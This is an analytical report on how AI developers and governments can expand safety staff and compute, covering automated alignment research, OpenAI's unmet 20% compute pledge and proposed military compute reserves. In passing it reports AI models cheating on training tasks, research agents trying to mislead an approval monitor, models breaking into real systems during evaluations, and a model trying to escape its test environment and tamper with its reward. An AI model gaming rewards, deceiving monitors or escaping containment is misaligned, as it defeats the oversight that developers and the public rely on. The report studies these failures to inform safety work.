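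If the 150 engineers spent three months on this, they contributed about 37 years of work. Recruiting 37 engineers and employing them for a year would have provided the same work, but much later.

The tasks included blocking outgoing traffic from computing clusters by default, removing accounts that had permanent access to sensitive systems, and retiring old infrastructure. They suited the 150 engineers, who already knew much of what the work required from building products on those systems and didn't have to be taught how to judge whether a model is deceiving them.

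Anthropic's account suggests that such judgement was harder to expand. The company trains models partly on practice tasks that reward success, and by spring it was producing these tasks faster than its staff could check them. Some tasks let a model earn rewards by cheating. When automated monitors flagged a task, a person had to decide whether the problem was real, and reviewers sometimes dismissed valid warnings. In April the company stopped changing its training tasks for about a month while it rebuilt the process, and in that time it flagged more than 10% of the tasks for problems such as cheating or faulty set-up.

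The extra security work also left a gap. Anthropic later found that models had broken into real systems during tests run by outside evaluators, and said its monitoring had overlooked evaluations, especially outside ones. This looks more like a mistake in setting priorities than a lack of engineering skill, and more staff would not have fixed it unless someone had known where to assign them.

Reassigning engineers can provide a temporary surge in staff, but it delays products. Engineers who have returned to their old jobs already know the security systems, so they would need less preparation next time. A developer could keep a list of them and practise calling them back, much as the defence studies recommend testing whether a factory can raise output.

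### Automated alignment researchers

AI agents may be able to take over some AI safety research. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested this on ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery, invented facts and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Two of the three authors work at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, and the agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8.

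For each behaviour, a set of agents first surveyed existing research. Five other agents then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent chose a training method, described it in a short paper, and submitted its code to an AI monitor for approval. The agent then trained a small model for about 30 minutes on one Nvidia H200. A separate program scored the result, and the agents shared their findings before trying again. They could not copy behaviour from a stronger model or train on the test questions.

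The score measured how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect result the new method closed:

(new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

A model that improves from 40% to 70% closes half of the gap to 100%. The researchers used three to five tests for each behaviour and combined the results with a geometric mean, which scores uneven results lower than an ordinary average does. For example, closing 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three tests gives a combined score of 40% instead of 57%. They disqualified any method that clearly reduced the model's performance in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

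For all ten behaviours, the top method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The methods the researchers picked for further checks worked on models up to 4.7 times as large and usually reduced the bad behaviour in longer simulated conversations too.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed 30 ideas covering seven of the ten behaviours. They had up to eight hours for each idea. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average.

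The comparison favoured the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The humans couldn't see their results and try again, while the agents tried about 150 methods per behaviour. Picking the best of so many noisy scores also exaggerates the winner's score. If all 150 methods were equally good and random error typically moved each score by 2 points, the top score would still be about 5 points too high. And on three of the seven behaviours, the human baseline was weak because no human idea improved every test without reducing general ability.

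The agents can run a broad search for roughly the price of one human proposal. Five agents running for 48 hours at about $4 an hour each cost $960. Training 150 small models for half an hour each takes 75 hours on an H200, or about $340 at September's rental price, and testing them costs extra. The researchers paid people $150 an hour, so one human idea cost up to $1,200.

The agents also needed less direction than expected. Starting them with a human idea did not improve their results in a comparison of 30 runs with one and 30 without.

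In a harder trial, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 tried to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model. In about 60 hours, using only about 2,400 training examples, it raised the model's alignment score to 65%. The version Anthropic released scored 72%. But the agent optimised for the same kind of audit that produced the score, and nobody checked for problems beyond the ten behaviours.

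Chen and colleagues caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most of these agents resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance. Others disguised test-like training data or tried to mislead the monitor. No cheating attempt produced a reported method. But the agents made little effort to hide their cheating, and an agent that made more effort might be harder to catch.

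The larger limitation is that this approach needs a reliable score, so it cannot find a failure that no one has thought to test for. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that much alignment research involves vague tasks that people find hard to check. Agents could then produce convincing work with systematic errors that neither humans nor other agents notice, even if no agent is trying to sabotage the research. The developer would wrongly believe its next model was safe.

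These agents could relieve a shortage of people to run experiments on known problems, but they increase the need for people who can choose good tests and spot misleading results. Most of those people are senior researchers, who are already scarce. Engineering teams similarly told MATS that experienced engineers corrected poor AI-written code, while beginners often accepted it.

### What a disbanded team takes with it

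AI safety researchers who leave a team are more likely to continue their work elsewhere than Raytheon's Stinger assemblers were, most of whom had retired by the time the company needed them again. In 2024, OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team, less than a year after creating it to study how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, joined Anthropic the month it was disbanded. Lazzaro (2024) reported that doubts about OpenAI's approach to safety might be helping rivals attract researchers.

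The field therefore kept skills that OpenAI lost. A rival that hires a researcher can almost immediately use what they know about designing experiments or reading a model's outputs. Published methods, test code, and ordinary programming and security skills also remain usable after a team closes.

Knowledge of one company's systems is harder to move or replace. Anthropic found that several faulty settings had accidentally trained models on their own private reasoning, which could teach them to hide it. The faults had built up in messy code over time. A newcomer can read that code but may not know which odd settings were deliberate or which warnings mattered last year. This also limits short placements. If an evaluator needs a month to learn a developer's systems, a four-month placement leaves three months for useful work, and a replacement needs another month to learn them.

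Colleagues' trust can disappear even faster. OpenAI fired three employees in the autumn, and two of them believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed their account and said they had broken its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC, one of them, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If he is right, new evaluators will need more time to learn things that employees might once have told them informally.

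Safety skills also go out of date much faster than missile skills. The Stinger's design changes so slowly that an assembler who left in 2004 could still teach the work in 2022. An evaluator who left in 2022 had never tested an agent that can work on its own for hours, and many of the tests from that time are now too easy. Keeping former staff on call is therefore less useful for AI safety than for a missile line, unless they keep practising.

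Steady hiring may matter more, because junior research jobs produce future supervisors, much as regular missile orders keep assemblers in practice. The organisations MATS interviewed expect to need fewer juniors for routine technical work within two to five years, as AI takes over more of it. If developers stop hiring juniors, they will save money at first but have fewer people to promote when today's senior researchers leave.

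## Reserving compute for safety work and emergencies

Evaluators and alignment researchers need accelerators, and during a shortage someone has to reserve them. A developer can promise its safety team a share of its compute. A government can pay for compute and give researchers access to it. A buyer can contract for the right to take over commercial machines in an emergency, and some defence analysts want the Pentagon to do this.

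### OpenAI's 20% pledge

OpenAI made the best-known promise to reserve compute for safety work. In July 2023, it created its Superalignment team and committed 20% of "the compute we've secured to date" to the team's work over four years. It disbanded the team ten months later. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that the team never received anything close to 20%, according to about six people familiar with its work. OpenAI did not respond to his request for comment.

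The team drew its compute from a budget that OpenAI reassessed every quarter. Between budget meetings, researchers could ask for extra accelerators, but managers routinely turned down this team's requests. Kahn's sources were anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or their shares. Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, publicly supported their account after he resigned, writing that the team was sometimes "struggling for compute".

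According to one source, OpenAI never told the team how it would calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% every year, 5% a year for four years, or 1–2% a year at first and most of the 20% in the fourth year. The promise covered only compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The table shows the share of OpenAI's total compute that the team would have received under each reading, assuming that the total grew 2.5-fold a year, the industry's recent rate.

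| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the 2023 amount every year | 20% | 8% | 3.2% | 1.3% |
| 5% every year | 5% | 2% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| 1% for three years, then 17% | 1% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 1.1% |

Even on the most generous reading, the team would get 1.3% of OpenAI's compute by the fourth year. On the last reading, OpenAI could have provided 1% in the first year without breaking its promise, and nobody could have proved a breach until July 2027. If OpenAI had promised 20% of each year's compute instead of 20% of the 2023 amount, the team would have been due almost 16 times as much in the fourth year.

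OpenAI's managers may have doubted that the team could use the full 20%. The team had about 25 members when it closed, so 20% would have been an average of 0.8% of the company's 2023 compute per member. But the team was asking for more compute when it had far less than 20%, and one source told Kahn that the shortage had stopped its more ambitious projects.

Kahn's sources also said that Ilya Sutskever, who led the team with Leike, was the only member with enough influence to argue successfully for compute. In November 2023 Sutskever voted as a board member to fire Sam Altman. Altman soon returned as chief executive, and Sutskever never came back to work. Five sources said the team's problems getting compute grew worse after that, while another said it had been short of compute from the beginning.

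### What developers disclose now

OpenAI and Anthropic published three long posts on safety and security between 18 August and 1 September 2026. None of them gives the share of the company's compute that goes to safety work. The closest figure is in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which estimates that automated monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference it monitors. Inference means running a trained model. If a developer has 100 units of compute and uses 30 for inference that it monitors, the monitoring takes another 6 units.

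Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) described this overhead as an extra 20% on aspects of training. This differs from the 20% OpenAI promised in 2023, which was a share of all the compute it had.

Monitoring has one advantage over the old pledge. OpenAI requires it whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, the predecessor of GPT-6 Astra, uses tools in an evaluation or in reinforcement learning (RL), which trains a model by rewarding success at practice tasks. The compute for monitoring therefore grows with the work it covers, and under this rule a manager cannot cut it without stopping the run. But this compute is used to catch bad behaviour, and alignment researchers cannot use it for experiments. A developer could report that a large share of its compute goes to safety when almost all of that share is monitoring.

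Outside evaluators might eventually check how developers divide their compute, but their first tasks at OpenAI are assessments of covert behaviour, monitoring and alignment tests, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The resources OpenAI listed for them include source code, training data and unfinished models, but no fixed amount of compute.

### Public research compute

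The $30 million that Congress approved for the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) in 2026 would rent only about 1,250 Nvidia H100s for a year at mid-October's transaction price of $2.74 an hour. xAI's Colossus opened with 80 times as many accelerators. CNAS calculates that private companies are investing roughly $23,000 in AI for every dollar of NAIRR money.

NAIRR also isn't set aside for safety. It supports AI research in general and scientific work that uses AI, so a group studying deception in models competes for computing time with a group studying proteins. If safety projects won a tenth of the budget, they would share about 125 H100s.

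CNAS wants Congress to increase NAIRR's funding substantially because rising prices could exclude academic researchers. While chips are scarce, a larger budget would mostly move compute from other users to researchers instead of adding to the total. The effect on those users would be small, though, because even a hundredfold increase, to $3 billion, would equal about 0.4% of what the largest cloud companies were expected to invest this year.

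Public compute is more useful for research on models that anyone can download than for testing the newest models, because developers rarely share copies of those. Anthropic now asks outside groups that test its unreleased models for cyber abilities to block every connection from the test environment except the one to the model's interface. The model runs on servers that Anthropic controls, and only the test runs on the evaluator's machines. A public body such as the UK's AI Security Institute, which tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 this summer, would therefore need a developer's compute for such tests even if it owned a large cluster.

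The US government has also considered a reserve for civilian emergencies. In 2020 a group of public and private organisations pooled supercomputers for research on COVID-19. NITRD's *National Strategic Computing Reserve* (2021), a blueprint from the federal programme that coordinates computing research, proposed making this arrangement permanent so that the government could activate it quickly in a national crisis. NITRD lists a pilot office whose members include the Army, the Department of Energy and the National Institutes of Health. The project was still in preparation more than three years after the blueprint, when a planning exercise produced a report in December 2024.

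### The Strategic Compute Reserve

On 18 August 2026 the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank, proposed that the Pentagon negotiate access to commercial data centres in advance (SCSP 2026). Operators would secure and certify their facilities in peacetime so that the facilities could switch to classified work in a war. The proposal is modelled on the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, which lets the military use commercial aircraft in emergencies without owning them.

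SCSP's main evidence comes from the war with Iran. US forces used the Maven Smart System, a planning tool built by the software company Palantir, to help find and strike targets. The figures come from a Pentagon spokesperson quoted in Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* (2026). Classified use of Maven rose 89% from one month to the next. Peak daily use of tokens, the small pieces of text that language models read and write, rose 4,425% to about 20 billion.

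The percentage is so large partly because the starting point was low. A rise of 4,425% means multiplying by about 45, so the earlier peak was roughly 440 million tokens a day. Google was processing about 480 trillion tokens a month in 2025, according to Signal65's *Governing AI Economics* (2026). That is about 16 trillion a day, or 800 times the Pentagon's later peak. Signal65, a consultancy, also cites reports that the telecoms company AT&T reached 27 billion a day.

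Twenty billion tokens a day is about 230,000 a second. If each accelerator handles 100 tokens a second, a deliberately low assumption, 2,300 accelerators could do the work if it were spread evenly over the day. A hundred times the wartime peak would be an eighth of Google's 2025 volume.

An ordinary day of the war may also have needed far less. DefenseScoop's *DOD planning to address compute ‘bottleneck’ that could hinder AI proliferation* reports that the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, put AI agents' use at 894 million tokens a day. Either agents accounted for little of the total or the 20 billion was an unusual peak. Stanley still called compute a bottleneck, said his biggest fear was failing to keep up with demand, and was seeking more capacity.

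These numbers suggest that classified compute is scarce, because most commercial data centres cannot legally take classified work. They don't show that a war would exhaust America's commercial compute. SCSP argues that a war with China would need far more compute than the Pentagon plans for. That is plausible, but a month of growth from a small base gives little idea of how much more.

Token counts also leave out training. In *The US military needs a commercial backup plan*, Carroll (2026) argues that armed forces may have to retrain AI systems quickly as a war changes, which can take thousands of accelerators at once. Carroll, a Space Force major and a fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, published the paper in April, four months before SCSP's proposal. She also used the Civil Reserve Air Fleet as a model.

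She opposes stockpiling chips in classified data centres because the chips would sit idle between crises, buying them would push up prices for everyone else, and there still might not be enough for a war with China. She would instead let commercial data centres run classified work in defined emergencies, using software to control who can see the data and to erase it afterwards. Google already protects sensitive but unclassified government data this way.

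The main objection is security. Commercial data centres have weaker physical protection than military ones and may employ foreign nationals, and Carroll accepts that software controls can fail. She thinks the risk may be worth taking if it means retraining an important model in days instead of weeks. SCSP's plan would reduce some of these risks by securing the buildings beforehand, but that costs money in peacetime and limits the reserve to sites that have passed inspection.

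The Pentagon is mainly trying to buy its own compute. Its 2027 budget request includes $29.5 billion for government-owned classified data centres and the accelerators to fill them, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal*. That is almost a thousand times NAIRR's funding for 2026. Even if Congress approves the money, the Pentagon will have to wait for chips, transformers and buildings like any other customer.

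OpenAI also favours dedicated government compute. In a May letter to the leaders of Congress, Lehane (2026), the company's head of global affairs, compared such compute to the Strategic Petroleum Reserve, the government's emergency stock of oil. His best example is Los Alamos National Laboratory, which could run OpenAI's o3 model securely because it already had a suitable supercomputer. OpenAI would benefit if the government bought machines to run OpenAI's models, but the example shows that a secure site is useful well before an emergency.

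The Army is trying to combine the two approaches. It plans to let private companies build data centres on its land in exchange for access to computing power (Nieberg, 2026, *Army plans to host new commercial data centers*). In March it conditionally chose developers for sites in Texas and Utah. A data centre inside a military base should be easier to guard than one in a business park, and private investors pay for the chips.

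### Storing chips or reserving access

Oil and missiles are worth stockpiling because they keep for years and can be used only once. An accelerator can be switched to emergency work and then returned to its owner, so there is no stock to rebuild afterward. The main loss is the work its owner had to postpone.

Storing accelerators unused, however, is expensive. At $2.74 an hour, an H100 left idle for a year loses about $24,000 in rent, less the cost of the electricity it would have used. Leaving 1,250 idle for a year would waste as much as NAIRR's whole budget. A stockpile also becomes a smaller share of the world's compute over time. If the total grows 2.5-fold a year, a stockpile that starts at 10% falls to 4% after one year and 0.6% after three. A contract for 10% of whatever capacity an operator has at the time keeps its share as the operator buys new chips.

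A rough formula shows when a contract is cheaper. Suppose the buyer pays the operator a retainer worth a fraction *r* of the normal rent, and pays *m* times the normal rent during emergencies, which take up a fraction *p* of the year. The contract costs

*r* + *pm*

as a fraction of a year's rent, while an idle chip costs roughly 1. The table uses invented terms, with a retainer of 5% and triple rent during an emergency.

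| Emergency time per year | Cost of the contract | Cost of stored chips |
|---|---|---|
| One week | 11% | 100% |
| One month | 30% | 100% |
| Four months | 105% | 100% |
| All year | 305% | 100% |

At these prices, the contract is much cheaper for short emergencies, but owning the chips is cheaper if the buyer needs them for more than about four months a year. A government with steady work for its accelerators should therefore own or lease them in the usual way and use a reserve for peaks. Steady use could justify much of the Pentagon's $29.5 billion request, since the military uses AI every day, but Carroll's objection applies to the part that would sit idle.

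The government already makes similar payments elsewhere. Breaking Defense's *How private capital and allied investment can refill America’s empty shelves* (2025) cites the Maritime Security Program, which pays shipping companies to keep vessels ready for war. The article also proposes call options on tanks and missiles, which would let the Pentagon buy privately stored weapons at a price agreed in advance.

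A compute reserve removes most of the production time from the lead time because the chips already exist. The parties still need time to agree terms, certify the site, get security clearances for staff and move other customers off the machines, but they can do nearly all of this before an emergency. The Defense Production Act already lets the president put defence orders ahead of others, but an uncertified site would still need to be secured and certified.

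A buyer who reserves compute by contract doesn't control the chips, and the data-centre operator might resist cutting off a hospital or a bank to provide them. Several buyers could also claim the same machines at once, as would be likely in a war over Taiwan. Such a war would stop most new accelerators from arriving just as the military and everyone else wanted more. Certifying sites and testing the handover in peacetime would reveal some of these conflicts early.

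The same design could work inside an AI developer. A safety team could have the right to take over, say, 10% of current compute within a day if a test reveals something dangerous, and the board would decide disputes. At other times the company could use the machines for ordinary work. OpenAI's pledge ran for four years but had no yearly schedule or clear method of measurement, and the managers who controlled the compute could refuse the safety team's requests.

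### Hardware or priority?

The Superalignment team's experience suggests that managers' allocation decisions limit safety work more than the supply of hardware does. Managers refused the team's requests for compute when it was far below its promised share, even though the industry's compute was growing several-fold a year. More accelerators would have helped only if managers had given some of them to the team.

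A later report gives weaker support for the same conclusion. *Senior staff departing OpenAI as firm prioritizes ChatGPT development* (Criddle, 2026) reported in February that OpenAI had moved resources from experimental research to the models behind its chatbot, according to ten current and former employees. The report concerned experimental research in general. California's November lawsuit claims that OpenAI's culture puts growth ahead of safety, but no court has tested the claim yet.

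Outside groups are limited more by hardware, or at least by its price. Some experiments are too large for them at any likely price. Anthropic recently trained one of its larger models on 80 flawed practice tasks to see how rewarding it for cheating would affect it. In simulations, the model tried to break out of its test environment and tampered with its own reward. An outside group would need access to a comparable model and training system to repeat the experiment.

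Even within a single developer, putting safety first means giving up more when compute is scarce. Suppose a developer has 100 units of compute, its safety team uses 10, and customers and training need 80. The safety team's units cost little beyond electricity, because they would otherwise sit idle. If customers and training need 120, the developer could have used every one of those units to serve customers or train models.

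H100 rents rose 22% between early August and early September, which gives a rough idea of how much the cost of reserving compute changed. The real cost to a developer could be higher if it had to turn away customers who would have paid more than the rent.

However, a higher price does not always reduce the amount of safety work, because alarm about a danger can outweigh the added expense. During the 2026 shortage, OpenAI accepted the expense of its new monitoring and said that its security changes had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It was alarmed because its agents had just broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and it believed Astra might be dangerous.

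Competition could weaken that effect over time. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported on 19 August that OpenAI had paused some work days after Anthropic insisted it didn't need to slow down, and that both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. A developer that gives more compute to safety while its rival trains the next model could lose customers and investors. But Anthropic disclosed twelve days later that it had also paused some training for several weeks, so the companies acted more alike than their statements suggested.

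### What happened to the paused compute

The pauses tested these priorities because they took accelerators away from training when developers could not buy enough of them. OpenAI stopped RL training for two weeks on its latest models meant for release. It also held back its largest planned RL run, which it restarted on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). On 1 September it was still delaying some smaller experimental runs.

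Some of the freed compute probably went to safety work. OpenAI said it was using smaller training runs and evaluations to study its models' behaviour and check its safeguards before restarting the large run. It also moved safety and alignment work to its new, more secure systems first. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic said how many accelerators the pauses had freed or how they were used next. Anthropic's transfer of 150 engineers doesn't show where the compute went, since it began in April and involved staff rather than chips.

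The pauses also stopped some safety work. Immediately after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI suspended research jobs in which its most advanced models could run code or reach the internet. Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models and briefly paused its own. Safety researchers work with the same dangerous models as other researchers and need equally secure systems, so an accelerator that is unsafe for training Astra may also be unsafe for testing it. Some machines may have been idle until engineers secured them.

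Even with secure machines, safety teams might have struggled to use them at short notice. If a developer with 100,000 accelerators paused runs that use a fifth of them for two weeks, it would free 6.7 million accelerator hours. In the study of automated alignment researchers, training all the small models for one kind of bad behaviour took about 75 accelerator hours. The pause would therefore free enough time to repeat that training roughly 90,000 times, and the study covered ten behaviours. Larger experiments would use the time faster, but researchers would need to design them first.

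Cloud companies can already use capacity that suddenly becomes available. CoreWeave's *Building for What's Next* describes a queue in which large training runs have priority and a backlog of interruptible research jobs fills any gaps. A safety team could keep approved experiments in such a backlog, ready to start when a training run stops. The accelerators would return to training as soon as the pause ended, unless the developer also raised the experiments' priority.
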